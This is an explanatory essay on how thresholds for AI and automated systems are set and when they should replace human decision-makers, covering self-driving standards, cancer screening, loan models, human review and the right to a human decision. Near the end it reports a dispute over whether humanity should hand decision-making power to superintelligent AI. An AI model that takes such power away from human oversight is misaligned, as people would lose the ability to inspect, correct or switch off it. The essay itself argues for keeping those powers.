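The department also commissioned six workshops, with 84 people in all, in Leicester, the smaller city of Stirling and the rural area around Acle in Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that most participants supported the benchmark, although many found it vague. One driver in Stirling complained that there were "15 different opinions about what it means".

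Participants accepted the phrase "careful and competent driver" only when it was clear that it meant better than average, and the facilitators used a graph that presented it as a "golden standard". The researchers admit that the graph may have won more support than the words alone would have. They also recommend criteria that equate the benchmark with the very best drivers. Under the draft standard, a careful and competent driver need only be better than average, which could describe a large share of motorists, so participants who endorsed a "golden standard" haven't necessarily endorsed this one.

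Facts about road deaths didn't settle much either. After seeing the figures, people who already thought most drivers were careful and competent tended to find the number of deaths and serious injuries proportionate to the amount of driving, while people who thought drivers were bad found the same number high. Many people outside the workshops don't know the figures. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* describes a survey in which 92% of people underestimated how many were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023.

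Participants agreed more about who should be in charge. They wanted the government to set the standard and independent bodies to check it, and they distrusted information that came directly from manufacturers.

### Why the draft describes behaviour

In June 2026, the government published ten draft principles and set the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. Under the principles, vehicles should obey traffic law, keep control, anticipate hazards, adapt to road and weather conditions, behave predictably, improve safety for everyone, interact safely with other road users and the emergency services, stay within their design limits, and suit the territory they operate in. Some respondents had also suggested explainability, but the department decided that other parts of the framework would handle it better.

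None of the principles contains a number. The Department for Transport considered targets such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and rejected them for several reasons. Britain has no large self-driving fleet to provide the data. Crash rates vary between kinds of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. Collision figures also arrive only after vehicles have been on the road, and the minister has to decide whether to authorise them before then.

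The arithmetic supports the department, at least for deaths. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its true death rate is below about 3 ÷ n per mile. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show it was at least as safe as American drivers. British roads have roughly five deaths per billion vehicle miles, so a fleet there would need about 600 million miles.

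Examiners can assess a vehicle's behaviour before it carries passengers. The agency that runs British driving tests has already adapted its examiners' framework for self-driving vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more precise benchmark, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. One driver in the Leicester workshops similarly suggested the advanced driving test.

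But good behaviour in a test doesn't guarantee fewer crashes. The department predicts that a fleet that behaves like careful and competent drivers will improve road safety. A vehicle might drive smoothly for months and then fail badly in a rare situation that no examiner tested. The Act requires the minister to report each year on how the fleet performs, so the government can check the prediction later and could add a numerical standard once the vehicles have driven enough miles.

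### Would a higher standard save lives?

The department argues against a higher standard partly because no one has defined one, and partly because it might delay self-driving vehicles that could save lives. Whether a delay would lead to more deaths depends on how fast the technology would improve under each standard.

Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 serious injuries a year on the journeys in question. Vehicles that are 20% safer are ready now, and vehicles that are 80% safer will be ready in three years. If the government waits for the safer ones, it prevents 5,600 injuries over ten years. If it allows the first ones now and they improve just as quickly, it prevents 6,200. If the lower standard removes the pressure to improve and the vehicles stay as they are, it prevents only 2,000. The department's argument is strong if manufacturers will keep improving their vehicles anyway, which researchers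 can study.

International rules also limit Britain's choice. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The regulations take effect in January 2027 and require manufacturers to ensure that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They too use the "competent and careful" driver as their general standard. If Britain demanded more, manufacturers would have to meet separate requirements to sell there.

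### The crash record so far

The best evidence about driverless vehicles comes from Waymo, which runs robotaxis in American cities. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's peer-reviewed research on 56.7 million miles its vehicles drove without a human driver up to January 2025.

| Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious injury | 85% fewer |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 92% fewer |
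| Injury to a cyclist | 82% fewer |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% fewer |

A separate study of insurance claims covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. It also used data that Waymo supplied, although insurers have their own reasons to get such figures right.

These reductions are so large that it may not matter much whether we compare the vehicles with average or careful drivers. In the earlier example, a vehicle with 85% fewer crashes than average would have 0.42 crashes per million miles, far below the careful driver's two. But we can learn very little about deaths from this record, because human drivers would cause less than one death, on average, over the same distance. The record also covers only one company, on roads unlike Britain's, and ended nearly two years ago.

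The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) questions whether the American results will apply to London's complicated streets. The committee heard from a former head of San Francisco's transport agency who questioned the companies' safety claims. Under the draft principles, which already address this problem, any comparison with human drivers should use similar places and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

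Public opinion may be based on much less data. On 27 June 2026, a Waymo taxi and a motorbike collided on the Old Kent Road in London. O'Malley (2026), in his newsletter *Odds and Ends of History*, writes that many people online treated a photograph of the scene as proof that self-driving cars are dangerous. One crash is too little data to estimate a crash rate, although it can reveal a fault that engineers need to fix. A non-driver in the Leicester workshops argued for patience, pointing out that nobody bans all human drivers after one accident.

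### Averages that hide harm

A fall in total injuries can hide an increase for some people. Suppose 1,000 people a year are injured on a city's roads: 800 in cars, 100 on motorbikes and 100 on foot. Self-driving cars halve the injuries to people in cars but raise those to motorcyclists to 150, perhaps because their sensors misjudge the speed of a narrow vehicle. The total falls by 35% to 650, but motorcycling becomes 50% more dangerous.

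Many of those who gave evidence to the Department for Transport wanted safety to improve for every group of road users, and 85% of those who answered the question supported a principle on equality and fairness. Some worried that vehicles might not recognise small children, wheelchair users or people with guide dogs. The draft sets a weaker standard, that vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group", which appears to allow a proportionate one. Someone will have to decide whether 50 more injured motorcyclists are disproportionate when 400 fewer people are hurt in cars. A rule that no group may become less safe would protect the motorcyclists, but it could keep a very beneficial system off the road until engineers had fixed the fault.

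Checking for such harm takes a lot of data. In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities. The researchers didn't record race or ethnicity, so the trial can't show whether the method works equally well across racial and ethnic groups. Recording it might not have helped much. In a minority group making up a tenth of the participants, there would have been about eight interval cancers with AI and nine without. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates would extend to about 2.3, so the trial couldn't rule out a doubling of the group's risk. A trial can therefore meet its margin for the population as a whole without showing whether the method is safe for the people who have the most reason to worry.

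### After the consultation

The consultation on the British draft closed on 9 September 2026. The next day, the transport technology association ITS UK published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), which calls the draft a strong and sensible foundation. The standard was still a draft when MPs debated self-driving vehicles on 25 November. The transport minister Justin Madders confirmed that the government would keep monitoring vehicles once they were on the road, as Salisbury (2026) reports in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*. The Institute of the Motor Industry welcomed this but objected that the draft sets no requirements for the technicians who repair the vehicles and recalibrate their sensors. A vehicle that met the standard when it left the factory might fail it after a bad repair.

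The government expects to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, according to *Driverless Vehicles*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Lightwood, 2025). It can already permit automated passenger services, but in London it needs the consent of the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee wants the authority to make the decision alone, and would also weigh congestion, wheelchair access and the jobs of private hire drivers, which a standard for safe driving does not cover.

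### Who should set the threshold?

A legislature has the best claim to decide which risks people must accept from one another, because voters can remove it. But Parliament used a vague phrase to set its standard, as did the European Union when it required "appropriate" accuracy. Legislators have good reason to be vague about technology that changes faster than they can amend the law, but this leaves somebody else to decide how accurate a system must be.

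In Britain, a minister decides how accurate is accurate enough, with advice from officials who can compare evidence, consult widely and revise the standard. Consultation mainly reaches people who already follow the subject. None of the 65 organisations that gave evidence in 2025 was listed as a disability group, though respondents repeatedly raised disabled people's safety. Publishing the list of respondents at least lets others notice which groups are missing.

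Sweden left more to the medical profession. Researchers chose MASAI's 20% margin, an ethics authority approved the study and waived written consent, and women could opt out. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce the method. Radiologists understand better than anyone what a missed cancer means and how much a second reading adds. But they also benefit when the workload falls, and their patients would bear any extra interval cancers. That is a reason to involve patients in choosing the next margin, though it doesn't make 20% the wrong one.

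Public deliberation can do this, as the British workshops and the citizens' juries on explainability showed. It is good at showing what people care about and which words they misunderstand. But the 84 workshop participants debated a phrase, and a graph changed some of their minds. It would have been harder to ask them how many extra injuries to motorcyclists they would accept for a given fall in total injuries, but the answers would have been much more useful to the people writing the standard.

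Markets also set thresholds, often without debate. Suppose the nurse's bank loses €4,000 on a typical default and earns €500 on a typical loan that the customer repays. It makes the most money by refusing anyone whose chance of default exceeds 500 ÷ 4,500, or 11%. If a wrongly refused applicant also loses €1,000 by going to a worse lender, counting that loss would raise the cut-off to 1,500 ÷ 5,500, or 27%, but the bank has no reason to count it. Passengers who choose the safest robotaxi put pressure on its maker, but a motorcyclist in the next lane isn't a customer and can't do the same. Liability and insurance can correct some of this by making companies pay for the harm they do to others, although the bank doesn't have to compensate the good borrowers it refuses.

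It is probably best for legislators to say whose safety must not get worse, for patients or road users to help decide how much of one harm to accept in exchange for less of another, and for specialists to turn that into a margin and a test. Whoever sets the threshold should publish the trade-off in numbers. If the MASAI protocol had stated that the researchers would accept up to 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women in return for roughly half as many readings, a woman invited for screening could have decided whether she agreed.

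## When should an AI system replace a human?

Suppose the nurse's bank agrees on an acceptance threshold with its regulator, and its loan model meets it. The model makes fewer mistakes than the bank's loan officers. The bank could let the model decide alone, have an officer check every decision, or send an officer only the doubtful ones. Researchers can measure which arrangement produces the fewest mistakes, and it is often the model alone. But some reasons for keeping a person involved don't depend on accuracy.

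### Experts against formulas

In 1928, the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 released prisoners by the sociologist Burgess. For each prisoner, he counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl know of no earlier comparison between expert judgement and a formula (*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996).

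In later comparisons, the experts had more information. In 1943, college counsellors predicted students' grades after interviewing them and reading their test results and an eight-page form. An equation that used only an aptitude score and school grades predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy, a 30-item scale correctly predicted the outcome for about 81% of 343 patients, while the psychiatric staff did so for about 45%. Many of the items were the staff's own impressions, so the scale's advantage came largely from how it combined them.

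In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas did at least as well in all but one, which he scored for the experts but should have counted as a tie. Grove and Meehl later reported on 136 studies, on subjects including medical diagnosis, job performance and bankruptcy. They called a study a tie unless one side was more accurate by at least as much as 60% right against 50%. Formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in eight, and the other 64 were roughly ties. The experts usually had more information than the formulas, and their experience made little difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

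In almost half of these studies, formulas and human judgment performed about equally well, so the argument for formulas is often that they cost less. Meehl estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

Meehl also gave the standard example of when to overrule a formula. If it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg, anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the prediction. However, people make such exceptions too often. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, cites two studies in which probation officers could overrule a formula's estimate of the risk that someone would reoffend, and their changes made the predictions less accurate.

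### People and machines together

Many people would expect a person and a machine to do better together than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this with 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each result as

g = (performance together − performance of the comparison) ÷ typical spread of performance

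so a positive g means that the combination did better. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| People with AI, compared with… | g |
|---|---|
| people alone | +0.64 |
| the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| the better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |
| the better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but on average the two together did worse than the stronger of them would have done alone. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. On identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with help, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

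In more than 95% of the systems reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the review provides little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Results were better for tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, than for decisions. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. The experiments predate today's models. If the pattern still holds, combinations of people and AI should now do worse than the AI alone more often, because AI now outperforms people on more tasks.

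*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) cites newer medical studies that found opposite mistakes. In a 2026 trial, doctors trained in AI literacy still followed faulty advice from a language model. In other research from the same year, the more common mistake was rejecting correct advice.

### When checking makes things worse

Suppose a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 950 right. A reviewer checks them all and corrects 20 of the 50 errors, but wrongly overturns 3% of the correct decisions, or about 28. That leaves 950 + 20 − 28 = 942 correct decisions, so her review has lowered accuracy.

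In general, if the system's accuracy is a, and the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share w of its correct decisions, then

Change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × w

The review helps only if a is below c ÷ (c + w). For this reviewer, that is 0.40 ÷ 0.43, or 93%.

| System's accuracy | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Correct decisions spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
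| 80% | 80 | 24 | 85.6% |
| 93% | 28 | 28 | 93.0% |
| 95% | 20 | 28 | 94.2% |
| 99% | 4 | 30 | 96.4% |

An organisation would have been right to introduce the review when its system was 80% accurate. If it kept the review unchanged as the system improved, the same reviewer would eventually do harm. A real reviewer might learn to overrule a better system less often, but the organisation could only find out by measuring her mistakes as well as the system's.

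The severity of errors matters as well as accuracy. If the 20 corrected errors are missed cancers and the 28 new ones are false alarms, the review is worthwhile as long as a missed cancer is more than 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

A very quick human review may make no difference. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on contested unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and other evidence. A human referee would check each draft, then sign or revise it. The state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee can't read much of a transcript in five minutes, so she would probably sign nearly every draft, and the AI would in effect decide most cases.

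### Passing only some cases to a person

The reviewer could help more if she saw only the cases the system was likely to get wrong. Suppose it sends her the 100 decisions in which it has least confidence, and these include 35 of its 50 errors. At the same rates as before, she corrects 14 errors and spoils two correct decisions, which raises the number of correct decisions to 962. She also reviews only a tenth as many cases. If the system's confidence did not help predict its errors, those 100 cases would contain only about five errors, and she would correct two and spoil about three correct decisions.

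The example assumes that she is as good at hard cases as at easy ones. If she corrected only 20% of the errors among them and spoiled 10% of the correct decisions, she would gain seven and lose six or seven. So it isn't enough to know when the machine is unsure. The better rule is to ask a person when

harm of a mistake × (machine's chance of error − person's chance of error) > cost of asking

Suppose a wrong loan decision costs €4,000. If the model has a 40% chance of being wrong about an applicant and the loan officer has a 30% chance, asking her to decide is worth up to €400. If the model's chance is 5% and hers is 6%, asking her is worth nothing.

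"Learning to defer" methods use past cases to learn which decisions to leave to a person. They need records of what both people and the machine decided in the same cases. In 2023, Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues tested one such method, CoDoC, on past British mammograms. Compared with the usual readings by radiologists, it produced 25% fewer false alarms without missing more cancers, and cut the radiologists' workload by 66%. Experiments with people are still scarce. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three that divided the task between person and machine in advance. The average effect was positive, but too uncertain to rule out a loss.

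### Machines that decide alone

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the eyes for this damage without a doctor interpreting them. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

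Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind the system, and his colleagues tested it on 900 people at ten American clinics and analysed the results for 819. They set the required performance beforehand.

| Measure | Required | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% |

The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the required level. The system would have failed under a rule like the MASAI trial's, which required the whole interval to meet the standard. If 100 people in 1,000 had the disease, the measured rates would mean 13 missed cases and about 84 unnecessary referrals.

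Whether an AI eye test that misses 13% of cases is good enough depends on what would happen without it. Many people with diabetes never see an eye specialist. In a 2024 trial, Risa Wolf and colleagues offered some young people with diabetes an AI eye test during a clinic visit and referred others to a specialist in the usual way. Everyone in the first group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% in the second. Such a test can therefore find far more disease than a specialist whom most patients don't visit. It also replaces a person at only one step, because a specialist still examines the patients it refers.

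The evidence is weaker in a newer case. In January 2026, as Politico reported, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions without a doctor. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. The company had compared its system with doctors in 500 urgent-care cases and reported that its treatment plans matched theirs 99.2% of the time. But urgent care differs from renewing prescriptions, and agreement with doctors doesn't show how patients fared. The eye trial, by contrast, compared the system with an independent diagnosis and set the pass mark in advance.

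### Is there a right to a human decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Having an employee pass the score on may therefore not be enough to avoid Article 22.

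Huq considers four kinds of justification for such a right when the state makes decisions about people, and concludes that nothing justifies it in general.

The first consideration is accuracy, and Huq thinks machines generally make fewer mistakes on tasks that both can do. The second is the person affected, who may want to take part in the decision or may feel that a machine treats her without dignity. Huq replies that an overworked official who judges her in a few minutes may be more humiliating than an impersonal program. The third is that the state should act on reasons and treat people as individuals. He answers that designers build reasons into a system when they choose its purpose and data, and that officials also rely on generalisations. The last is the wider effects of automation, such as the power it gives to governments and large companies. Huq shares this worry but doubts that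 scattered individuals could correct the imbalance by demanding human decisions one at a time.

He would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which inspectors would protect by testing and auditing the whole system. The law professor Cary Coglianese goes a little further in *A Right to a Better Decision*, his review of the article for The Regulatory Review, and suggests that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions where these are better. Both make an exception for decisions that require fundamental choices about values. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also concludes that Article 22 has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity, but wants the law to find other ways to support human agency.

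Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the argument that machines should decide because people decide badly. They argue that decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations, which a comparison of error rates leaves out. This is a version of the double-standard debate, and here too it helps to ask what those considerations are and whether involving a person would serve them.

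### Who answers for the decision?

One reason to keep a human decision-maker is that somebody then has to answer for the result. A model can't lose a licence, pay compensation or face the person it has harmed.

But the law can hold an organisation responsible even when no person approves each decision. The company behind the eye test, for example, carries malpractice insurance for it. Keeping a person in the process can also put the blame on the wrong party. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The Nevada referee could become one if she signed rulings she had no time to check. A claimant who lost benefits by mistake would blame her, although the state had chosen the system and given her only five minutes for each ruling. Responsibility is therefore a good reason to decide, before the system starts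 work, who will pay for its mistakes and who must fix them, but a weaker reason to have someone approve each result.

### Who can put it right?

Huq discusses the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose application for housing assistance failed an automated background check. The check had flagged her by mistake, and nobody noticed until one conscientious official looked into it. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* that individuals need a right to challenge such decisions, in addition to rules for the system as a whole.

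Huq objects that people like Catherine Taylor won't be the only ones to appeal. People with more money, education or confidence will appeal more often, and some of them will have no case. Officials can't easily tell which appeals are deserved, and each undeserved success does harm, for example by taking a home that a needier family could have had. He thinks it would be better to spend the money for appeals on correcting the system's data for everyone.

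He is right that appeals can add errors, but better data next year won't get Taylor housing now. Her appeal would also show the agency a fault that an audit might miss. The two aims conflict less if the agency limits what a reviewer can change. An official could correct a wrong fact, such as a criminal record that belongs to someone else, and run the system again, but not replace its decision with her own. This would help the nurse if the bank had mistyped her income, but not if the facts were right and the model weighed them badly. An appeal on that ground would need a reviewer with wider powers, and the bank would have to measure how often the reviewer improved the decision.

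### Mercy and discretion

*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants thought AI was suitable for clear-cut decisions, such as fining someone for running a red light, but not for those that involve moral judgement or qualities that are hard to define. They valued what the paper calls "negotiability", the ability to go beyond the formal criteria and work flexibly around the system. For example, a loan officer who knows that an applicant missed two phone bills while caring for her dying father may decide not to count them.

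Huq replies that mercy can't support a right because, by definition, nobody is entitled to it. That doesn't settle whether an institution should be able to show mercy. People might reasonably prefer a court that sometimes makes exceptions, even if no defendant can demand an exception.

His evidence about how officials use discretion is harder to answer. In 2005, the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more freedom to depart from a simple formula. Afterwards, the differences between judges' sentences for similar cases grew, and nearly doubled in some places. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too. A loan officer may likewise show more mercy to applicants who are articulate or who resemble the officer. A bank could reduce this problem by requiring officers to record each exception and comparing the exceptions across groups, but it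 couldn't list every good reason for an exception in advance, so it couldn't put them all in the model.

### Skills that fade and systems that stay

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before they began using it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may have caused part of the drop.

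A hospital that uses AI still needs doctors who can work when the system fails, and experts who can judge whether a new version is any good. The loss of a skill may do no harm when the machine that replaces it is better and always available, and few people mind that accountants have become worse at long division. A hospital could preserve its doctors' skills by scheduling some examinations without AI, but the patients who get them would lose the benefit of the system. Measuring the loss of skill more precisely wouldn't settle whether that is fair to those patients.

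Fading skills also make a decision to automate hard to reverse. Crootof (2019) names this concern in the title of *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*. She mentions reports that an Estonian team was designing an AI judge for claims of up to €7,000, with appeals to a human judge. Estonia's justice ministry later denied that the project existed. But if a court did adopt an AI judge, let its junior judges go, and saw its caseload grow to match the machine's speed, it couldn't return to human judges within a year, even if the machine turned out to be unfair.

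The habit of relying on human judgement can be just as hard to reverse. Grove and Meehl complained that most professionals still relied on their own judgement after 66 years of evidence in favour of formulas. A switch from humans to an AI system can also sometimes be undone. Huq describes how, in 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using an effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes after pressure from residents. The city went back to human decisions, which found far fewer defective pipes.

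The bank could guard against both kinds of dependence by letting loan officers decide a small random share of applications without seeing the model's score. The officers would stay in practice, and the bank could keep comparing them with the model. It should also lend to a few of the applicants the model would refuse. Some of those loans will go bad, but without them the bank will never learn which of those applicants would have repaid, and it needs that evidence to reconsider its use of the model.

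### What a hospital's staff and patients wanted

In November 2026, Bjelogrlic and colleagues reported on six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals with health workers, patients, carers, students and other staff. Between 20 and 29 people attended each one. Participants rated the importance of possible measures for making AI transparent, and 84% rated the ability to request human review of an automated decision as essential. For the next most popular measures, which included explaining the main factors in a decision, the figure was 68%.

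The participants also rated, from 1 to 10, the minimum transparency they would need to accept each of five uses of AI. The average rose as the AI became more deeply involved, from about 6.5 for a chatbot that informs patients to more than 7.7 for a system that influences treatment. Triage, diagnosis and a tool that summarises documents for doctors fell in between. A briefing of up to 20 minutes on what technical explanations can and can't do changed the ratings by at most a quarter of a point.

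The study was small, the participants were volunteers, and their individual answers varied far more than the averages did. They rated imagined systems, so their ratings don't show what they would do as patients. They preferred human review, despite evidence that it can lower accuracy. They may have overestimated how much a reviewer would help, or they may have wanted someone to be accountable to them even if the result was no better. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and evidence about error rates should change participants' minds only if they overestimated the reviewer. Participants were also less keen on a proposed right to human contact in the most serious cases, where they doubted that the hospital could provide it.

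### The dispute among AI companies

The same month, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about handing much more decision-making to AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about giving AI life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued for keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

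According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. The companies compete, which is a reason to judge the arguments separately from the people who made them.

Amodei's distinction is useful. A passenger chooses where a driverless car goes, and people broadly agree on what counts as driving well, but they don't agree on how a society should divide its money or punish its criminals. Many small tasks can still add up to something like government. If the same few models decided who got loans, jobs, benefits and bail, they would shape people's lives as much as many laws do. "Keeping humans in charge" is ambiguous, since it could mean that a person approves each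 decision or that people can inspect, change and switch off the system. The evidence against checking every decision isn't a reason to give up those powers.

### Screening, sentencing and hiring

These considerations carry different weight in different settings.

| | Eye screening | Sentencing | Hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone check the right answer? | Yes, with a fuller examination | Only partly, because judges disagree about what punishment is for | Only partly, because employers see the performance of only those they hire |
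| What happens after a mistake? | Another test may catch it | The person may lose years in prison | The person can apply elsewhere, unless others use the same system |
| What would a person add? | A second opinion on doubtful images | Judgement of blame, and mercy | A chance for unusual candidates |

Screening is the easiest of the three to hand over to an AI system. Patients and doctors agree on the aim, few people want leniency to affect the result of an eye test, and researchers can test the system against a reliable diagnosis.

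Sentencing requires a prediction of whether someone will reoffend, which formulas have a good record of making, and a judgment about how much punishment he deserves for what he did. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Smith, Huq compares two people who believe that a laptop's screen is blue. One has looked at it, and the other knows only that it is blue nine tenths of the time. The second person's belief may be a sensible bet, but he would believe the same thing if the screen were red. If courts punished people for belonging to a group that usually offends, innocent members would gain nothing by obeying the law. A court could therefore use a formula to estimate risk and still need a judge to decide the sentence. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court took a similar view when it ruled that a risk score cannot be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community.

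Whether an AI system should replace human recruiters depends heavily on how many employers use the same system. A participant in one of Woodruff and colleagues' German workshops worried that if every company used it, someone it rejected could send a thousand applications and fail every time. Suppose human recruiters wrongly reject a good candidate 30% of the time. If five employers decide independently, the chance that all of them reject her is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If all five use one system that makes this mistake only 20% of the time, that chance is 20%. Real recruiters share many prejudices, so their decisions aren't fully independent and the true gap is smaller. Still, each employer could make fewer mistakes with the system while far more good candidates were rejected by every employer. A regulator could reasonably let one company replace its recruiters but object if a whole industry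 did the same.
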